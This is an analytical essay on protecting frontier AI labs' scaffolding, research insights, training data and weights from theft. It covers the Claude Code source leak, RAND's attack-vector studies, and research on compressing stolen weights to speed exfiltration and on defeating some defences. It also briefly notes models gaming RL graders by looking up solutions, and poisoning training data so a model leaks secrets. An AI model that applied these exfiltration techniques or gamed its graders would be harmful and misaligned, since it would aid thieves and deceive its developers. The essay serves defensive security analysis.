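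Other automatic methods have produced gains. Zhang and colleagues cite one that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. *MemoHarness* (2026), which adapts its scaffolding from past experience, scored 80.6% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.4 points more than Codex. Its developers warn that comparisons with finished products don't always isolate the scaffolding. Several teams are competing to top this benchmark, and scaffolding tuned to its tasks may do less well on other tasks.

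Models differ in how well they improve scaffolding. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested them on another agent's scaffolding and found a clear difference in seven of ten pairs of models. A model can also work on its own scaffolding, as in *Self-Harness* (2026). A thief who steals a capable model can therefore use it to help write the scaffolding it needs, but can't use stolen scaffolding to produce a frontier model's weights.

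Better scaffolding can also take a lot of compute to run. With Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness scaffold fed the model a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 79,400 for Terminus 2. Much of that text probably repeats from one step to the next, which reduces the compute needed to process it, but a thief with few chips might still have to use a simpler scaffold.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's private scaffolding public through a small packaging mistake, so nobody had to steal it. Developers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before publishing there, a company with private code normally runs it through a bundler, which combines the files and scrambles the code. The bundler can also produce a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original so that engineers can trace faults. According to Trend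 Micro, a security company, Anthropic's bundler, Bun, creates source maps by default, and the project's list of files to leave out of the package did not cover them. Version 2.1.88 therefore included one. Axios reported that the map pointed to an archive of the full source, about half a million lines, on Anthropic's cloud storage.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, noticed the file and posted a link to the code, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). Security researcher Roy Paz told Nolan (*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026) that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

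Competitors probably benefited most from seeing how Claude Code assembles the model's prompt, which heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes. The code also contained dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed finished. Axios lists an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle and a function that lets Claude review its last session for lessons. Nolan reports further evidence of an unreleased model, internally named Capybara, that a separate mistake had revealed days earlier. The leak did not include customer data or credentials. Paz was more concerned that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help a sophisticated attacker work around the company's safeguards.

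Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then users of the code-hosting site GitHub had copied the source more than 40,000 times, according to the article *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic then filed over 8,100 copyright takedown requests, according to heise online, but that figure seems to be the number of repositories affected. According to a PCMag report reproduced in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, GitHub first said it was processing notices for a network of 8,100 repositories, and Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

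Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), posted the day after the leak, reports that a programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, hoping to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The best-known project of this kind is Claw Code. Its developer, instructkr, claims in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* that it received 50,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, within two hours of publication. AI tools can rewrite leaked scaffolding so quickly that a lab has little hope of recovering it through the courts.

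There is little evidence that rivals gained much from the leak, which VentureBeat called "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". The closest is in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents. It found that Codex had become more like Claude Code between the two versions it examined. Codex had adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks and its plugin format, and had added an automatic check on the agent's actions that resembles one in Claude Code. But customers write hooks and plugins themselves, so Anthropic could hardly keep the terms or the format secret, and OpenAI may have developed the check independently.

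Nobody seems to have published a test of a rival's agent before and after the leak. Even with such a test, it would be hard to separate the leak's effect from everything else that changed in those months, including the models. METR's earlier result suggests the effect would be small. Replacing a bare loop with Claude Code had not measurably improved Opus 4.5, even though Anthropic designed Claude Code for models of that kind, so there is no obvious reason to expect that studying its code would greatly improve a rival's agent. Rivals may have learned more from the list of unreleased features, which showed them what Anthropic was working on.

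### The case for scaffolding as the main prize

Claude Code is a product for customers, but a lab may have better software that it never ships. Its researchers might run large teams of agents on a single problem, with programs that assign the work, launch experiments and compare the results. Outsiders couldn't reverse-engineer this software, because it would never reach a customer's machine, and they might not know it exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class scaffolding as an algorithmic insight, and the case for protecting it as one is much stronger for these internal systems than for a coding assistant.

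Some evidence suggests that private scaffolding can be far better than public scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the open scaffold SWE-agent and 72% to 75% with xAI's own scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2, an agent called ForgeCode scored 81.8% with Opus 4.6, over five points more than Meta-Harness. The Meta-Harness researchers could not reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code and suspected that it depended on unpublished components.

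A lab's evaluation tooling might be worth even more to a thief than its agents. An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so to tell whether a change helped, a developer has to run many tasks many times and score them reliably. The automatic methods for improving scaffolding have to do the same, because they can improve only what they can measure. A thief who took a lab's private tasks and scoring programs could use them to keep improving scaffolding long after any stolen agent code was out of date.

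Scaffolding could also reduce the need to steal weights. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 scored 65.5% in the full scaffold, two points above GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold and more than ten points above GPT-5.4 in the minimal scaffold. A company that already has a model close to the frontier might gain more from a better scaffold than from a second model of about the same quality.

The same experiment weakens the case for stealing scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues wrote the scaffold that raised GLM-5.1 by 13 points and described it in their paper, so others can build something similar. Stolen scaffolding may also work poorly with a different model. Zhang and colleagues mention a scaffold that LangChain tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. A thief would have to adapt the stolen scaffolding, and a team able to do that could probably write decent scaffolding of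 its own.

Software for coordinating very large teams of agents is harder to dismiss, because the public tests involve only one agent or a handful. Outsiders can't tell how much better a thousand coordinated agents do than a thousand working separately, or how much of the difference depends on methods that only the lab knows. If those methods add a lot, a rival with a good model and plenty of chips might well prefer the software to another set of weights. A criminal gang that can afford to run only a few copies of a model would have little use for it.

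## Are research know-how and training data worth more than the weights?

A lab may know things its rivals don't, such as how to coordinate a thousand agents. RAND calls such know-how "algorithmic insights." Its first report called weights the crown jewels, but in the second, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that certain insights are "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model." Whether this is true depends mainly on how much an insight improves a model and how soon the thief would have found it anyway.

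### What counts as an insight

Insights about training include the Transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use, and rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the training program adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Insights about inference and deployment make a finished model cheaper or better to run. One example is storing its weights at lower precision.

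Scaffolding appears in two of these categories. The report's main text lists it under insights about running a model, but an appendix lists frameworks such as ReAct under post-training, next to methods that teach a model to use tools. The overlap makes sense because labs now train models to do much of what scaffolding used to do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave out anything already public, such as the basic mathematics of training a neural network, unless a lab has built it into its own software.

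### Using one model or building the next

A thief can start using a model almost as soon as they copy its weights, whereas a stolen training method gives them nothing to run until they train a model with it. But they can apply the method to every model they train afterwards, including ones that come out long after the stolen weights would have become outdated.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors described it in 2017 would have gained no model, but they could have made each new generation of language models they trained much more useful.

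The example also shows that the value of a stolen method depends on timing, because in 2017 hardly any language model was worth applying RLHF to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that the technique would have been a waste of time even on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. By the time models were large enough to benefit, anyone could read how it worked. A stolen method is an advantage only until the thief would have had it anyway, so if that would have taken eight months, the theft saves eight months, however many later models use the method.

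### How much compute is a year's lead worth?

One way to measure know-how is by the extra computing power a rival would need to do without it. RAND's figure that the compute requirement halves every eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. At that rate, a lead of *t* months in methods is worth a factor of 2^(*t*/8) in compute. For one year, this is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A company with 100,000 chips and this year's methods could train as good a model as one with 280,000 of the same chips and last year's methods.

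The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so a year's lead could be equivalent to having 1.8 to 5.3 times as much compute.

Even if 2.8 is right, a single theft would probably bring less. The figure covers everything the field learned in a year, much of it public, and a thief who took one technique would get only part of the gain. Gains from separate techniques also don't simply multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most individual changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

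Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates models' capabilities from their benchmark scores, puts it at about six. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, now has a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests the highest figure.

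The table converts each estimate into the value of a lead. It includes a seven-month lead because, according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | One-year lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times the compute | 1.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
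| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across benchmarks | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 3.8 times |
| MIRI | Matching a capability that already exists | 60 times | 11 times |

A high estimate means that each month of a lab's lead is worth more compute, but also that followers are matching old results with far less compute. As far as anyone knows, they mostly do this without stealing, so a high estimate doesn't necessarily make theft more attractive.

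Insights about running models are also valuable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, after accounting for competition and cheaper chips. Some of that saving presumably comes from smaller models that match larger, older ones, so better software for running the same model would save less.

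### Where the gains come from

In the same Epoch AI article, Ho argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, but isn't sure the numbers support this. If Ho is right, a thief who took only the training code would miss a large part of a lab's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that some improvements help more when a developer has more compute. In their experiments, a Transformer needed about eight times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest score, but 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that two such improvements, the Transformer and Chinchilla, account for 88% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla corrected how developers divided compute between model size and the amount of data.

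Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate far to reach the scale of a 2023 frontier model. But if they are right, know-how is worth most to thieves who already have a lot of compute. The most valuable insights of the period were also free, since Google published the Transformer in 2017 and its sister company DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022.

### Secrets first, weights later?

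The leading labs no longer routinely publish discoveries like these. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasized this change in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that labs needed to protect their algorithmic secrets from foreign governments years before they needed to protect weights to the same standard. He wrote that GPT-4 would be of little use to China without the recipe for making it, and that weights would matter greatly only once models were much more powerful. But researchers in San Francisco, he said, were already inventing the methods for building those models and discussing them at parties.

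Aschenbrenner expected compute efficiency to improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth ten times the compute and a four-year lead a hundred times, which matches his estimate that the secrets could be worth "10x-100x compute". By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips might triple Chinese labs' computing costs.

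He correctly predicted that the next advances would come from new methods, and he named reinforcement learning as one of them. Within months OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

The long American lead did not appear. Epoch AI has never measured a gap of more than 14 months between the United States and China. The average gap is seven months, which at Aschenbrenner's own rate amounts to a factor of two, well short of ten. The lead in methods alone may be even smaller, since Chinese labs' more limited compute presumably explains part of the gap.

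Aschenbrenner could answer that China kept up because the secrets leaked, as he predicted they would within 12 to 24 months. Public evidence can't settle this, because a company that steals a method and one that works it out for itself may end up with very similar models.

His view that securing the weights could wait has held up less well. He made an exception for the weights of a model that could automate AI research, because a country that stole them could use them to catch up at once. Such a model was a distant prospect in 2024. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. There are early signs of this at OpenAI too. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

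A thief who steals a model that is good at research can both use it and build its successor with it, so RAND's distinction between weights and insights weakens as models improve. Protecting secrets before weights was reasonable in 2024, but the few years that Aschenbrenner allowed for securing weights have mostly passed.

### Can the thief use what it steals?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a training recipe has little value to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to follow it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. But a small group could use a fine-tuning recipe or a scaffolding method to improve a free model, or make it more dangerous, without training anything from scratch.

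Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a company that does train its own models probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute by copying the leaders' innovations. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Even if those two companies understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, they might need three months to train their own version, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can also copy the two companies' methods.

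That analysis concerns ordinary copying, such as hiring a rival's researchers or working backwards from public information. A spy could learn more, because a lab's internal records show which ideas failed and which worked only in small models. Rivals can't easily infer this from a finished product. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI suggest that these records can cost billions of dollars to produce. The thief would still have to test the successful methods on its own systems, but could skip many of the failed ideas.

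DeepSeek is RAND's main example of good methods offsetting a shortage of hardware, but it also shows how much hardware a developer still needs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute. That figure excludes earlier research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

### How long does an insight stay exclusive?

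In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how long the best downloadable models took to match the closed models that began each new phase of AI. Downloadable models matched OpenAI's o1 8.5 months after its preview in September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Benchmarks may understate the gap. Kimi K3 outscores Anthropic's Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own combined measure, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

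These times suggest that a stolen insight often saves a developer less than a year. But they are counted from a model's release, and a thief could steal the insight earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A rival that stole its methods the day training ended would have gained those seven months, plus any time it saved by not having to work out the methods itself.

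How quickly rivals catch up also depends on what they can see. Other labs learned from o1's release that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, and several had their own versions within months. A subtle improvement to the training process may not be visible in the product and could stay secret for years, unless an employee takes it to a new job. But if it resembles the published improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, it is probably worth less than a factor of two.

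Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate what any particular theft would be worth. That is reasonable in a guide to defences, since each lab can decide which of its secrets matter, but it means their comparison with "any single model" is a judgement unsupported by any calculation. The compute figures are the best available substitute. By most of them, the leader's entire advantage in methods is equivalent to having roughly two to four times the compute, for a company seven months behind. A developer with a $1 billion training budget would have to spend another $1 billion to $3 billion to get the same effect. It might well prefer the methods to a model that will soon be out of date, though most criminals would be better off with the weights.

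### What made-to-order training data costs

Raw data needs separate treatment because RAND excludes it and because the data labs compete over has changed. Rivals can collect much of the text for a model's main training themselves, but later training relies more on material that people create for the purpose. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks and write reference solutions and grading criteria for them.

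A reinforcement-learning task consists of an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. For example, an environment might imitate Airbnb with invented listings. The instruction could be to find the cheapest two-bedroom home in a city on certain dates, and the grader would check the answer.

*An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) draws on information from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights. Part of that premium must compensate the supplier for lost sales, but the labs' willingness to pay it also suggests that they care about keeping good tasks from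 their rivals.

These sums are small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, according to a 2025 press report cited by Barber and Denain. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has since reached almost $40 billion a year. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that the compute for training on a single task costs about $2,400. If that is right, a thief who stole ordinary tasks would still have to pay more than half the cost of using them.

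### How much does the data matter?

Data can matter a lot even when it is fairly cheap. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the company's gains came from what it did after the main training. They also believe that training environments bought from outside suppliers played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

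Neither example separates the effect of the tasks from the effects of more compute and better training methods. The three also depend on each other, since a lab that spends more on reinforcement learning without enough varied tasks may waste much of the money. Stolen tasks would therefore help most if the thief already had the chips and a working training system but too few tasks of its own.

### Could a thief get similar data elsewhere?

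Developers can build ordinary programming tasks for training automatically from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automatic system that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects on GitHub. The system kept a change only if at least one of the project's tests failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This and other filters left 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, those tasks would have cost roughly $5 million to $50 million to buy.

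Companies also sell other kinds of task. More than 35 companies have started building environments, and Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large American supplier of training data, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American labs. Prime Intellect publishes its environments for anyone to use.

Reliable graders are harder to replace. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. Developers may need many rounds of testing to stop this. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. Labs also build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they know more than any supplier about subjects such as AI research.

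Even a very good collection of tasks might not suit the thief's model. If a model fails every attempt at a task or passes every one, the results don't show which approaches work better. Developers therefore want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks that a lab chose for its newest model could be too hard for a weaker one. A company that is some way behind might get more from the lab's records of successful attempts, which it could use directly as training examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer this kind of training because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

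## How hard is each asset to steal?

RAND asked experts about the theft of weights in 2024 and of algorithmic insights in 2026, and concluded that insights are harder to protect, partly because they are smaller. A valuable research idea may fit on a page, while a frontier model's weights fill a terabyte or more, all of which a thief who has broken into a lab's network still has to get out unnoticed.

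### How long copying takes

An attacker who can send data out of a lab at 10 megabits per second, a fraction of the speed of a good home connection, would need just over nine days to send a terabyte (8 trillion bits). A 500-word page, at about 24,000 bits, would take roughly two thousandths of a second.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One page describing a method | 3 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds |
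| The file that exposed Claude Code's source | 59.8 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| The weights of a one-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 9 days |
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 terabytes | 14 days |
| The text used to train DeepSeek's V4 models | about 130 terabytes | 3.3 years |

The real speed could be very different. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, the terabyte would take 13 minutes. An attacker might still go slowly because a sudden surge of outgoing data is easy to spot, so size protects the weights only if the lab monitors or limits its traffic. Neither measure helps much with insights, because a limit tight enough to stop a page of text would also stop staff from sending email.

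The weights' size also doesn't stop someone who can plug in a drive and walk out with it, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. RAND's SL4 therefore bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

### Can a thief shrink the weights first?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that an attacker could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller before sending them. The one-terabyte transfer would then take about 14 hours at 16-fold compression, or a little over two hours at 100-fold. Labs already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they stop at about fourfold because the compressed model has to work well straight away. A thief can compress further by accepting a copy that needs some further training before it is useful.

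The lower figure has better evidence than the higher one. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is strictly a factor of 14. The restored model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Restoring it took about 0.01% as much data as the original training.

A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% after roughly fivefold compression and to 48.5% after roughly tenfold. That may be because the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much restorative training as the smaller model. The figure of 100 is an extrapolation from a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights stayed close to their original values even at 160-fold compression. Brown and colleagues did not fully test what that model could still do. A multiple-choice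 test also doesn't show whether a compressed model can still work through a long task as an agent, an ability that is much of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

These ratios also apply only if the lab stores its weights at 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3's weights already use about four bits, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shorten the transfer from 14 days to about four days.

The time saved by compression matters only if it helps the thief avoid detection, and it helps most when the lab already limits its outgoing traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so a transfer lasting *T* days has a 0.999^*T* chance of going unnoticed. For the nine-day transfer, this is already 99%, and compression adds almost nothing. But if the lab restricts outgoing data so tightly that the attacker can use only a hundredth of the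 speed, the terabyte takes two and a half years and the chance of success falls to 40%. Sixteenfold compression shortens this transfer to 58 days and raises the chance to 94%.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because a busier attacker is easier to notice. Their model also omits the computation that compression requires on the lab's own machines, which might reveal the attacker.

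They tested three defences:

- Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress made compression only 3% to 10% more costly.
- Rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing how the model behaves, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. The researchers could cheaply undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder.
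- Hiding a mark in the weights, which records where a copy came from and when, took a tenth of a second and survived further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

Brown and colleagues favour the hidden mark because it is cheap and fairly robust, but it only helps the lab trace a theft afterwards. They recommend strict limits on outgoing data to prevent theft, though they did not test these limits. A server that produces only text can have a much lower limit than one that produces video, so they suggest keeping the language model off the machines that send images and sound to users.

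### Attacks on weights

An attacker has to reach the weights before transferring them. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from exploiting software faults to bribing staff. For most of them, it found evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system.

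The experts helped RAND score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five attacker classes. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success. The scores therefore don't measure the chance of stealing a frontier model, which would probably take several such steps against better defences. But a state can try repeatedly. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

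Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers, and the class that includes criminal gangs and insiders, but higher for state operations. This suggests that some attackers far less capable than a state could use the other 30, at least against a weakly defended target.

The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. Many experts with a national security background said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND thinks its scores may understate the threat.

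Defenders nevertheless have a big advantage with weights because hardly anyone needs to read them. Customers can question a model, and researchers can run experiments on it, without seeing its weights. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a few servers and let people use them only through software, without being able to copy them.

RAND asks for the first part of this as early as SL2, which forbids copies on laptops and other personal devices. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this rule eliminates whole categories of attack. A thief who steals a researcher's laptop doesn't get the weights, though the laptop may still hold credentials that help the thief reach the servers. The rule also fails if the lab overlooks a copy. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy is enough for a theft even if the rest of the security is excellent.

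### Attacks on insights

A lab's researchers need to know its methods to do their jobs, so the lab can't confine these insights to a few servers. To find out what this means for security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended, and ten took part remotely in their own time. The team also held eight interviews. It listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier study.

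| Category of attack | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access controls | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people) | 5 | 7 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
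| Suppliers | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six of the 44 as new. Three involve watching or listening to people at work. Two others exploit what former employees know and what a skilled questioner can coax out of current ones. The sixth is corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

The lists differ by more than these six, because the second study also merges some of the older entries and divides others. The four categories of conventional hacking at the top of the table shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, surveillance and physical access together grow from 15 to 25. The number of vectors doesn't measure risk, since it depends on how finely the list is divided. But the shift makes sense, because a hidden microphone that can't copy a terabyte of weights can easily pick up an idea.

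The scoring was cruder than for weights. Participants gave yes-or-no judgements on whether an attack was feasible and whether the lab could counter it. The researchers added up the answers to each question, converted the totals to a five-point scale, and compared the two scores to see where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong. These scores measure agreement among the experts more than how easy an attack is, because an attack they all thought barely possible would score as high as one they all thought simple. The published study describes the scores but doesn't list them, so readers can't compare them with the 2024 figures for each attack vector.

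The experts thought some attacks were feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. These attacks rely on the lab's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless handling of departing staff. The experts also gave tampering with open-source software high feasibility scores for all attackers, but thought tampering with hardware was much too difficult for the weakest two classes.

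### Why human sources worried the experts most

The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence first. Some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to explain in conversation, and participants said even an idea like the attention mechanism, which is central to the Transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret. When they leave for another job, they take what they know with them. Security software can't detect any of this, so the lab may never find out what it has lost.

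Only three of the twenty participants specialised in human intelligence, so the ranking doesn't just reflect a panel dominated by that specialty. It is also consistent with the 2024 study, in which experts considered insiders a significant risk to weights.

People can also give away secrets without speaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which security testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. A frontier lab ought to do better than an ordinary company, but its researchers also work at home and while travelling.

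These examples are among the easiest to steal. Nobody could pass on the code of a complete training system in a conversation over dinner, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that large and complex insights are harder to steal. A thief who overhears an idea may also have to fill in missing details.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a weights file is worth far less than the whole, so interrupting the transfer halfway would prevent most of the harm. But an insight can be useful even when it's incomplete, so a spy caught halfway through a conversation may already have learned the important part.

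### Dividing up the secrets

A lab that can't keep its know-how in one place can still limit how many people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this practice, called compartmentalization, the central principle of insight security. They illustrate it with a hypothetical lab where one team has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

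If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its communications, but Chen and every other employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team, which sends her a summary that answers her question and leaves out the recipe.

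The higher levels enforce this separation by technical means. At ISL3, each compartment has a code name and its own list of authorised staff, and the summary must pass through a channel that raises an alert when something unusual crosses it. At ISL4, two members of the recipe team must approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a mark that would identify her as the source of a leak. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, and two people deliver the answer in person on a storage device.

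ISL2 probably brings the biggest improvement for the least trouble. The lab only has to change its habits, and from that level on, an attacker who takes over Chen's account gets a summary instead of the recipe. The later steps mainly stop people from getting around the rule, which matters more if one of them is a spy.

The drawback is that Chen may not know what to ask. Someone who saw both the recipe and the data might notice a connection that neither team would find alone, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The lab's leaders also need a broad view to decide what to build next, so they are attractive targets however well the lab has divided everyone else's knowledge.

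### Where scaffolding fits

Neither RAND study rated scaffolding separately, so how hard it is to steal has to be inferred from its properties.

Scaffolding is probably easier to steal than weights but harder than the simplest insights. It is small enough to copy in under a minute at the speed assumed above, so limits on outgoing data offer little protection. Many engineers need the source code to do their work, which makes it hard to confine to a few servers. But nobody can memorize half a million lines of code the way they can remember a simple idea. An engineer could explain the design to a rival, but the rival would then have to write the program. To get the program itself, a thief has to copy files, which leaves traces that a lab can look for.

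This applies only to scaffolding that the lab keeps to itself, not to programs that customers install. Software that coordinates large teams of agents may be easier to protect, because most researchers only need to use it. The lab could run it on its servers and let staff submit tasks without seeing the code, much as it does with weights. The engineers who maintain the software would still need the source code, but there would be far fewer of them than researchers who use it.

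Training data is also hard to place on this scale. The full collection takes longer to copy than the weights, but a thief may want only the best tasks or the rules for selecting the text, and those could be as small as source code. RAND did not rate the full collection or these smaller targets.

### What the highest levels demand

Guarding a file and guarding what people know differ most at levels 4 and 5, which are meant to stop states. The insight measures in the table are in addition to those for weights.

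| Level | For weights | Added for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security | Separate encryption for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof rooms; approval for foreign travel; remote work only from approved sites |
| 5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security | Staff with government clearance or equivalent; one compartment per person for the top secrets; no remote work; possibly living on site |

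The measures that protect weights also affect staff. SL4 includes a programme for detecting insider threats and occasional tests of employees' integrity. But most of the restrictions apply to a few machines and the people who go near them, so a researcher who only uses the model through approved software could work much as before.

The measures for protecting insights would affect researchers outside the office too. At ISL4, researchers would have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure, submit papers and blog posts for review, and let guards search them when they left a secure area. ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, so a lab might have to take foreign researchers off its most important work. Some of them would presumably leave, taking what they already knew with them.

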